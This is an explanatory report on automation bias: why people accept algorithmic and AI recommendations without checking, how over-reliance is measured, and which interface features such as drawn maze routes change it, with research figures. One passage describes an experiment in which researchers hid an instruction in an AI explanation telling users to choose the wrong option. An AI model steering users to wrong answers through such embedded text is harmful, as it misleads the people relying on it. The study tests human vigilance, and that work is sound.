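# Automation bias: why people accept algorithmic recommendations unchecked, and which interface features change that

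## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other available information contradicts that output. Most of the research comes from cockpits and hospitals, but the bias also occurs in routine work. For example, a worker at an online shop sorts product photographs using software that proposes a label for each one, such as "sandal" or "boot". She either presses a key to confirm the label or opens a menu to change it. She spends about seven seconds on each photograph, and the software is nearly always right. At some point she confirms "sandal" for a picture of a boot, which she would probably have labelled correctly if she had typed the labels herself.

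Her mistake is a commission error because she acted on a wrong recommendation. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The worker would make one if the same software also marked damaged photographs and she let a damaged one through because it was unmarked.

In both cases she could have seen the problem by looking. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes being able to check part of the concept. If the photograph were too blurred for anyone to tell a boot from a sandal, accepting the wrong label would be an error but not a biased one, because the worker had nothing to check the label against. The paper also excludes errors by people whose workload gives them no reasonable chance to check. Seven seconds gives her that chance with a photograph of a shoe, but would not if she had to read a contract.

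The same philosophers call the bias weak when the person never consults the contradicting evidence, and strong when the person sees it and follows the system anyway. Researchers cannot distinguish the two if they record only the key press. The right remedy might depend on which form is present, because getting people to look at the evidence does little for someone who has already looked and deferred to the system.

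The EU's AI Act uses a looser definition. Article 14, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), says the people who oversee high-risk systems should stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under that wording, the shop worker shows the bias whenever she confirms a label without looking, including the many times the label is right.

### Cockpit aids in the 1990s

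The term "automation bias" comes from research on flight decks. The aviation industry was automating cockpits to reduce human error, but Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University suspected that the aids would cause new errors. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes four years of joint work on what the group called automation bias. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues defined it as the omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

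That definition already includes a theory of the cause. Other researchers attribute the same errors to excessive trust in the machine. Alberdi et al. (2009) object even to the word "over-reliance" because, they argue, it encourages a wrong picture of why people err and so favours remedies, such as training, that do not address all the causes. It seems safer to define the bias by what people do and treat the cause as an open question. In the rest of this report, "over-reliance" refers to a rate and implies no particular cause.

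In an early simulator experiment from 1992, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes later simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a message about an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine because of the message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

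### The flight task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied automation bias in the laboratory, where they could give people the same task with and without a computer's help. According to Skitka's NASA report, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When their aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, or a gauge moved into its red zone, they had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events across the eight flights.

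Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended responses. It failed on 12 of the 100 events. It did not announce six of them, and for the other six it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments, which were on the same screen, were always accurate.

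Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six false recommendations. One student followed none of them and 23% followed all six. There is no comparable figure for students without the aid because they received no recommendations.

According to the article's abstract, students without the aid outperformed those with it. They clearly did on the 12 events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid did better, responding correctly to 88.67 events compared with 83.68. By subtraction, the aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The experiment therefore does not show that the aid made people worse at the task, and the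 aided students' higher overall score does not show that they were checking the aid.

The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so the percentages may not hold for pilots carrying passengers. The pattern did recur in a follow-up that Skitka reports, in which 144 students, working alone or in pairs, followed an average of 3.25 of six false recommendations. Neither having a second person on the task nor adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation made a detectable difference. Teaching people beforehand about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59, from 3.84 under the usual instructions, but had no measurable effect on omission errors.

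### Over-reliance and under-reliance

When a system makes recommendations, a user can go wrong in two ways, and each needs its own rate. Over-reliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong. Its measure is the share of wrong recommendations that the user accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting a recommendation that is right, and its measure is the share of right recommendations that the user rejects. Both are conditional rates: the denominator of one contains only the system's errors, and the denominator of the other only its successes. (A persistent form of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm known to be imperfect even when it is more accurate than the person.)

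Reporting one rate without the other can mislead. In an invented example, users work through 100 yes/no items with a system that is right on 80 of them. One group uses interface design A and another uses design B.

| Invented example | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Agreement with the system | 90% | 74% |
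| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 50% |
| Correct final answers | 82% | 74% |

On a yes/no item, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. The number of items users get right is therefore the number of correct recommendations they accept plus the number of wrong ones they reject, which is 76 + 6 = 82 for design A and 64 + 10 = 74 for design B. Design B reduces over-reliance by 20 percentage points but lowers accuracy by 8 points. A person who accepted all 100 recommendations without checking them would have scored 80%, more than the users of design B.

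In general, if the system is right on a share p of yes/no items,

accuracy = p × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − over-reliance).

With p at 0.8, a one-point rise in under-reliance lowers accuracy as much as a four-point fall in over-reliance raises it. If both rates stayed as they are in the table, design B would be more accurate only with a system that was right less than about 57% of the time. Accuracy also counts all errors as equally bad, which they often are not. Design B prevents 4 acceptances of wrong advice but adds 12 rejections of right advice, so it is the better design if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than three times the harm of rejecting a right one. That could well be true when software misses a tumour, but it is unlikely when software recommends a shoe.

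### Measures that miss it

The agreement rate is easy to collect because any system that logs key presses records it, but it is a poor measure of over-reliance. Suppose a third group accepted 60 of the right recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones. It would agree with the system on 74 items, the same as users of design B, but its over-reliance would be 70% instead of 50%. The problem gets worse as the system becomes more accurate, because nearly all agreement is then with correct recommendations. Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know because they plant the errors, but in most workplaces nobody knows at the time.

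Stated trust is also a flawed measure because people do not treat a system the way they say they do. The pilots who shut down an engine on one message are an example. In the 1999 flight task, users estimated that the aid was correct about 82% of the time, when it was actually correct 94% of the time, yet they followed most of its false recommendations. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports a similar case from medicine, in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when it was labelled as AI but still relied on it. Trust is still relevant, since Skitka's students who believed more strongly that the aid improved their accuracy also made more commission errors, with a correlation of about 0.6. But that correlation does not make a questionnaire a substitute for counting the errors people accept.

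Satisfaction is an even less direct measure of automation bias. A person can like an interface because it is quick, and it may be quick because it never makes anyone stop to check a recommendation. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, as summarised by Romeo and Conti, ratings of trust and preference were inversely related to performance.

Even the share of wrong recommendations accepted needs a baseline. Some people would have called the boot a sandal without any help, so the software didn't cause their error. One solution is a control group that does the same items unaided. Another is to ask each person for an answer before showing the recommendation, then count how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) regards such switches as the clearest measure of the bias. However, making people decide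 first is itself a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting a recommendation, so this method may reduce the bias it is meant to measure.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, receives the advice "60", and then settles on 50, the weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined if the advice equals the first guess. It measures how much the advice influenced the person, but not whether that influence was good. In this example, the person should have moved further if the jar holds 60 sweets, and should not have moved at all if it holds 40. Measuring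 over-reliance therefore requires computing separate weights for good and bad advice.

Studies of automation bias use different measures. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists several, including accuracy after right or wrong advice, the proportion of wrong advice followed, and a two-dimensional score by Schemmer and colleagues that separates reliance on the AI from reliance on oneself. In the 35 experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, the most common measure was agreement with incorrect recommendations. Two papers that both report "over-reliance" may therefore have measured different things.

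### How large the effect is

The older benchmark comes from medicine. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed studies of computerised decision support, with a focus on healthcare. The meta-analysis, set out in full in Goddard's doctoral thesis, pooled four experiments that compared clinicians who received erroneous computer output with clinicians who handled the same kind of case without it. In three experiments clinicians read electrocardiograms, and in the fourth nurses looked for medication errors in drug infusions. Clinicians made the error suggested by the output in 231 of 427 decisions (54%) when they received it, and in 172 of 407 (42%) when they did not. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), which is the source of the often-repeated figure that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

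The 42% baseline error rate is as important as the 26% increase. Without a control group, a researcher would have reported that clinicians followed wrong advice 54% of the time, even though the advice accounted for only about 12 of those 54 percentage points. The analysis also rests on just four studies of text-based systems, and Goddard calls it small and indicative.

Her thesis also gives switching rates from four further studies, in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the computer in 6% to 11% of cases. In most of these studies, the computer helped more often than it harmed. In one, 12% of cases changed for the better and 6% for the worse. In another, correct answers rose from 29% to 50% overall, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong.

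Individual results for newer AI systems are often larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammogram images, each with a suggested cancer-risk category. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The experimenters supplied the suggestions themselves and presented them as a new AI system's output, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often a hospital's own software would mislead them.

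Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, covering 19,774 participants in healthcare, national security, finance, public administration and other fields. They identify trust and task complexity as the main drivers of automation bias and professional experience as the best protection against it. They also conclude that explanations often increase acceptance of a system without making decisions more accurate. They report no pooled effect size to compare with the 26%. Their review excludes preprints and conference proceedings, which is a real gap because researchers in human–computer interaction publish much of their work at conferences.

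Three studies in the review found no evidence of automation bias. In one, on decisions about teachers' employment, people followed the algorithm's advice selectively, when it matched their existing stereotypes. The other two, with police officers and with mental health diagnoses, pointed to confirmation bias, the preference for information that fits what one already believes. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain the radiologists who disparaged the advice but still followed it. The reply has some force, but researchers who do not record what people thought beforehand can still mistake agreement based on prejudice for deference to a machine.

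The evidence is thinnest for the systems that people now use most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites work on the bias ranging from an accountability experiment of 2000 to the mammography study and a 2025 preprint on how people evaluate AI-generated suggestions, and much of this research predates chatbots. Fluent, assured prose plausibly makes wrong advice harder to resist, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a then state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. This is good evidence that the bias occurs with language models. Finding out whether it is stronger than with a cockpit display or an electrocardiogram printout would take an experiment that gave people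 the same wrong advice in both forms.

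## The view that people accept advice because they do not think hard about it

One explanation of automation bias is that people barely think about the recommendation. They judge it by a simple cue, such as the fact that it came from a computer, without examining its content. The theory behind this shallow processing is older than the term "automation bias". Around 1980, persuasion researchers were trying to explain why an expert speaker won people over in some experiments, made no difference in others and put people off in still others.

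The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed two routes to agreement. Someone on the central route thinks about the arguments and agrees if they hold up. Someone on the peripheral route goes by cues, such as the speaker's expertise or likability, without thinking much about the issue. They called their theory the elaboration likelihood model, using "elaboration" to mean thinking about the content of a message. People take the central route only if they have the motivation and the ability to assess the arguments. Someone who doesn't care about the issue will go by cues, and so will someone who cares but is distracted or knows too little to judge.

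Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction between systematic processing, in which people weigh the content, and heuristic processing, in which they apply rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right". In later versions of the model, people can do both at once, and they stop thinking once they feel confident enough. When software is nearly always right, a few days of correct labels might make a user confident enough to stop thinking about them.

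In an early test, Chaiken (1980) gave people a message containing two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable source. People with a personal stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments, regardless of the source. People without a stake changed their opinions more when the source was likable, regardless of the number of arguments. But people can notice that a message contains many arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number may have been just another cue, like the source's likability.

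### The student exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, raised that objection and designed an experiment to avoid it. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its policies and wanted taped policy statements rated for broadcast quality. Each student heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

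The experimenters varied three things. Half the students read that the changes would come the following year, when the exam could affect them, and half that they would come in ten years. Half read that the recording was based on a report by a local high school class, and half that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. Half heard strong arguments, which cited data such as a recovery in test scores at universities with the exam, and half heard weak ones, such as the story of a friend of the author who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions had eight arguments and were equally long, so the quality of the arguments could influence only students who thought about what they heard.

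The table gives the students' average opinion of the exam in standardised units, where a higher number is more favourable.

| When the exam would start, and who wrote the report | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year, high school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years, high school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

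On average across the cells, strong arguments raised opinions of the exam by about 1.1 units when it was a year away and by about 0.3 when it was ten years away. The expert source raised them by about 0.1 units when the exam was a year away and by about 0.7 when it was ten years away. The third row comes closest to automation bias, because students with nothing at stake liked the exam almost as much after weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission as after strong ones.

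The students also listed the arguments they could remember, and those with nothing at stake remembered as many as the others. They had evidently taken the arguments in, but argument quality affected their opinions less than it affected the others' opinions. People can therefore process evidence shallowly even when they have seen all of it, which is a problem for any study that assumes people have thought about evidence because they looked at it.

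The pattern is clear, but the change in the effect of the source only just reached statistical significance. A comparison group of 18 students who heard no recording had an average opinion of −0.18, and only the groups that heard strong arguments about an exam in the following year differed significantly from it. The experimenters chose the strong arguments by pretesting which ones drew favourable thoughts, so "strong" here means convincing on reflection, not necessarily correct.

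Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, when they showed students magazine advertisements with strong or weak arguments and either sports celebrities or ordinary people as endorsers. But Stiff, in the meta-analytic review *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, preferred Daniel Kahneman's model of attention to the elaboration likelihood model. A later dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, calls the results of studies on whether a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking "somewhat unstable".

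### From a taped speech to a recommendation on a screen

The shop worker who labels photographs is in much the same position as a student hearing about an exam ten years away, because a mislabelled boot has no consequences for her. The theory predicts that she will accept correct and incorrect labels at similar rates, but will begin to tell them apart if the errors start to matter to her. Her over-reliance should then fall without a matching rise in under-reliance. If she instead rejected more labels of both kinds, she would have become more suspicious without thinking harder about them.

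A label such as "AI diagnosis" or the name of a respected hospital is the equivalent of the Carnegie Commission here. According to the theory, it should sway people who are not thinking about the case and make little difference to those who are. But in one study, radiologists rated advice lower when it had an AI label and still relied on it, so respect for the source can't have been the cue they followed. A defender of the theory could reply that the cue was the mere presence of an answer. That may be true, but if anything on the screen can count as a cue, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

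With a chatbot, the cues include the length, polish and citations of an answer, which can make it look well supported to someone who examines none of it. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) summarises two findings consistent with this. Li and Aral found that links and citations raised people's trust in AI search results even when the citations were wrong or invented. An analysis of a large set of conversations with AI search tools found that the number of citations influenced which answers users preferred, much as the number of arguments may have influenced people in Chaiken's experiment. Both findings concern trust and preference, not whether anyone caught an error.

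The theory predicts that polish with no bearing on accuracy will make hurried people accept more wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives this some support. Participants who saw a language model's explanations relied on the AI's predictions more than those who saw the predictions alone, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. However, the participants who saw the most persuasive explanations also took the longest to answer, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared. Their times varied widely, but as a group they don't seem to have skimmed. They may have thought about a plausible wrong explanation and found it convincing, in which case more thought would not have helped.

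Finally, if one click on an accept button finishes the task, the worker never has to form her own judgement. The button's prominence may matter too. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* reports that varying which of two people in a conversation was more visually prominent affected the ratings of viewers with little personal involvement, but not those of highly involved viewers. By analogy, a large highlighted recommendation should have more influence on someone who has little at stake. The theory also predicts that if designers remove the ready-made answer and leave the information, people will have to think about the information to answer at all.

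### What workers say about their own thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 real tasks and reported thinking critically while using the AI for 555 of them, or 59%.

Among the features of the task, confidence in the AI was the clearest predictor of reported critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (logistic regression coefficient −0.69). Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in generative AI had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for confidence about the particular task.

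The reasons workers gave for not thinking critically match the theory's two conditions, motivation and ability, fairly well. On motivation, 55 workers mentioned tasks that seemed trivial, 44 mentioned lack of time, and 11 felt that checking was not their job. A sales representative with a daily quota said they used AI to save time and had little room to ponder the result. On ability, 58 workers described difficulty inspecting the output, for example because they did not know the subject. A further 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, which is closer to a cue than to either condition.

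All of this is self-reported, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused using less effort with thinking less critically. The direction of cause is also unclear. Confidence in the AI may lead people to stop checking, but people who check may also find mistakes and lose confidence. The survey is good evidence about the reasons workers give, but it cannot establish how often they accepted something false, because nobody checked the output of the 936 tasks.

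### The circularity objection

Behavioural studies have a different problem, which is circular reasoning. Suppose the shop worker confirms the label "sandal" for a boot. An observer concludes from this mistake alone that she wasn't thinking, and then uses her lack of thought to explain the mistake.

It is easy to misjudge how hard people thought about advice by looking only at whether they accepted it. As Lee and colleagues point out, someone who uses AI output without editing it may have examined it carefully and decided that it needed no changes. Someone else may reject a recommendation without reading it because they are prejudiced against computers.

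To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need a sign of thinking that they can observe both when people accept a recommendation and when they reject it. The exam experiment used the difference between students' reactions to strong and weak arguments. The size of that difference indicated how much the arguments' content had influenced students, whether they liked or disliked the exam overall.

### Learning as a sign of thinking

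*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) measured incidental learning, which is what people pick up while trying to do something else. Only people who think about an explanation, rather than just copying the answer, should know more afterwards.

Participants looked at pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up in three separate questions. The first measured what the participant already knew, the second came with one of several kinds of help, and the third measured learning. For participants who improved, the score was

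learning = (final score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score),

which is the share of the possible improvement that they achieved. Going from 50% to 75% correct gives 0.5.

The simulated AI was always right, although the instructions described it as right only most of the time. Accepting its answer was therefore never a mistake, so Gajos and Mamykina did not have to infer shallow processing from errors. They ran three experiments, each with a different form of AI help. In each experiment, participants also answered some questions without AI and then saw whether they were right, sometimes with an explanation.

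| AI help on the second question | Improvement while helped | Learning with AI help | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning when also given an explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

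All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time. But when the explanation came with a recommendation, there was no statistically significant gain in learning compared with telling people only whether they were right. The same explanations taught people when given as feedback on an answer. People also learned when the AI gave no recommendation and they had to work out the answer from the explanation, and this result held up in a replication with at least 270 new participants. The theory predicts such learning when the screen shows no ready-made answer.

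In their second experiment, Gajos and Mamykina expected people to learn if they had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, because this cognitive forcing function had reduced over-reliance in earlier work. It did not produce learning. They suggest that people who have already answered may reflect more on their own knowledge without engaging more with the AI's reasons. If so, a fall in over-reliance may mean only that people are sticking to their first answer, rather than examining the recommendation more carefully.

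The pattern may have other explanations. Participants may have paid more attention to feedback on their answers than to an AI's suggestions. In the explanation-only design, green arrows pointed to the explanation, while in the other AI designs they pointed to the recommended answer. Each form of AI help also had its own experiment, so 0.34 and 0.21 come from different groups of people. And since the AI never made a mistake, the experiments could not test whether people who learned more would also have caught more errors. I still count the experiments among the best evidence for shallow processing, because their sign of thinking does not depend on whether people accepted the answer.

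The theory also implies that some people will process advice more deeply than others. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that an analysis of more than 100 studies by Louise David and colleagues found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. But people differ in need for cognition, a personality trait defined by how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Petty and colleagues suggested in 1981 that this trait would affect which route people take. Gajos and Mamykina measured it with four questionnaire items in the explanation-only experiment and its replication. People above the dividing score learned more from the AI's explanations than those below it (0.39 against 0.26), while the two groups did not differ detectably in the conditions without AI. This fits shallow processing, but it also fits the rival account that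 skipping the check is a sensible way to save effort. On that account, people who enjoy thinking have less reason to skip the check because they find the effort less of a burden.

### Time, gaze and evidence consulted

A more direct approach is to record what people do before they decide. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion with or without an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option, and 87% of participants given this test missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

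These figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look. In the task with the hidden instruction, every participant's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it, so they had little reason to read on. Other things being equal, the 283 people in the analysis spent about 46% less time on the final decision when the AI agreed with them, apparently saving their attention for disagreements.

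Final answers were also correct more often when people took under two seconds (75.1%) than when they took over twenty (66.8%), so a fast click is weak evidence of carelessness. Harder cases probably took longer, which means the comparison doesn't show that thinking made people less accurate.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small eye-tracking study of software for planning nurses' shifts, found that adding explanations raised the median share of viewing time spent on the area with the AI's advice from 18.8% to 23.7%. People also looked less intensely at the shift plan itself. The paper suggests that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but people may have read about the plan instead of checking it. Gaze data alone cannot distinguish between these interpretations. A study would need to plant errors in the advice to do so.

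Møller and colleagues asked 917 participants questions about short online videos, and gave most of them a chatbot with access to the same videos. For one group, the researchers set the chatbot to give accurate answers in the first two rounds and then, without warning, plausible but wrong ones in the third. They also logged whether each participant had played more than half of the segment containing the answer before responding.

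In that third round, participants answered 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones without having watched the relevant segment. They got only about 20% of these right. People who had no chatbot and had not watched the segment scored 29 to 32 percentage points higher, so the wrong advice caused much of the low accuracy. Participants who had watched the segment scored only 5 to 9 points lower than watchers without a chatbot. Most of the harm therefore came from the weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the contradicting evidence. However, participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

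Their confidence averaged around 4.5 out of 5. It was virtually the same with or without AI, and slightly lower when people had not watched the segment, so it was not a useful warning sign. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how critically they think.

The viewing log avoids the circularity objection because it records checking separately from acceptance, but it does not record why people skipped the video. While the chatbot was accurate, participants who skipped the segment were only about 5 to 8 points less accurate than those who watched it, and the chatbot also made people faster. Some who skipped may not have thought about checking, while others may have decided, after two rounds of good answers, that it was not worth the time.

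## The view that skipping the check is a sensible saving of effort

The participants who decided that a check was not worth the time may have been right. On the rival account of automation bias, people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, and in low-stakes work the effort is often greater. They let some errors through as a result, but they would make the same choice again if someone showed them the figures.

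As a rule, checking a recommendation pays when

chance the system is wrong × chance the check finds the error × loss from an uncaught error > checking cost.

The checking cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether a recommendation is right. Suppose the shop's software also proposes the material of each shoe, and the worker can confirm it only by opening the supplier's data sheet, which takes 20 seconds. At $12 an hour, that time is worth 6.7 cents. The software gets 5% of the shoes wrong, and the data sheets reveal 80% of its errors. In 100 checks she would spend $6.67 worth of time and catch four errors, or $1.67 per error caught. If a wrong material does less than $1.67 of damage, she should accept the software's answer without looking.

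| Invented example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| 5% error rate, 20-second check | $1.67 |
| 5% error rate, 10-second check | $0.83 |
| 1% error rate, 20-second check | $8.33 |

Halving the time it takes to check a shoe halves the break-even loss, which is the loss per missed error at which checking becomes worthwhile. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% multiplies that loss by five, because the worker has to check five times as many shoes to catch each error. Users therefore have less reason to check a more accurate system.

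A high over-reliance rate is therefore not enough to show that someone is working badly. Suppose a wrong material does $5 of damage. With the 5% system the worker should check every shoe, and she will still accept one of every five wrong recommendations, an over-reliance of 20%. With the 1% system she should check nothing, so her over-reliance will be 100%. In both cases one error per 100 shoes gets through, but with the 1% system she also saves the time spent checking.

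The rule can give different answers for different items. If the worker notices that the software gets 30% of suede shoes wrong, the break-even loss for suede falls to 28 cents, so she might check the suede shoes and accept the rest unchecked. The rule leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads someone to reject a correct recommendation, and the effort of correcting errors. Beck and colleagues varied the effort of correction in a 2025 annotation experiment.

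Sometimes the only way to check an answer is to do the task oneself. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a rational person would accept the system's answer instead. Let P_AI be the chance that the system is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right working alone. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and doing the task takes effort worth λ. Accepting is then worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, and working alone is worth P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

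P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β).

Because working out an answer always takes effort, it can be sensible to accept advice from a system that is less accurate than oneself. Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, a wrong one costs 50 cents and avoiding the effort is worth 5 cents. Someone who is right 90% of the time should then accept the answers of any system that is right at least 85% of the time. Even a person who knows all these numbers would give up some accuracy to save the effort.

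### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether the effort of checking affects how much people over-rely on AI. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. They suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanations didn't make errors easier to find. They therefore chose mazes, a task in which checking can be much easier than solving.

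Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Solving a large maze means trying one dead end after another, but checking a drawn route only requires following a line. Another group received the route in words beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on) and had to trace it themselves.

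Participants first practised with feedback. They then worked through 30 mazes without feedback, six of them with wrong suggestions, or half as many if they had the largest mazes. Most received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes. The first comparison, between no explanation and the drawn route, involved 340 people, and another 170 received the written route. A further 114 people solved the largest mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

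The table shows how much each change reduced over-reliance. The estimates come from a statistical model and are not percentage points. If the interval includes zero, the experiment found no clear effect.

| Change | Maze size | Estimated reduction in over-reliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller maze, no explanation | 10 × 10 instead of 25 × 25 | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Drawn route instead of no explanation | 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
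| Drawn route instead of no explanation | 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Drawn route instead of no explanation | 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn route instead of written route | 25 × 25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawn route instead of written route | 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 50-cent bonus instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. It made no detectable difference in the smallest, which people could solve easily without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in the 25 × 25 mazes too, but did not find a clear one. In an unplanned analysis, accuracy also rose in the largest mazes, so participants were not just rejecting more correct and incorrect suggestions alike. Written routes were no better than no explanation at any maze size.

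To see how far over-reliance could fall, the researchers made the errors in the largest mazes even easier to spot. For 16 new participants, the drawn route stopped where it hit a wall, and for 15 others, it turned blue from that point on. Over-reliance in the blue-route group was 0%. That result covers only 45 decisions, with three wrong suggestions per person, but it suggests that people rarely follow a system when they can see at a glance that it is wrong. The blue route is less helpful as a model for designers, because software that can detect its own illegal moves could presumably avoid making them.

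The last experiment measured how much people would pay for explanations. Seventy-six people chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer changed after each choice until it approached the point at which the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in the 25 × 25 mazes than in the 10 × 10 ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one. In the 25 × 25 mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so these differences are about 2 cents, but they are in the direction that the effort-saving view predicts.

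The experiments make it hard to argue that over-reliance is a fixed feature of human thinking. They are less decisive against shallow processing, which also predicts that people will over-rely less when a bonus raises their motivation or a drawn route makes the suggestion easier to assess. To distinguish shallow processing from a sensible saving of effort, an experiment could tell people the system's true error rate, vary it, and measure whether they check in proportion.

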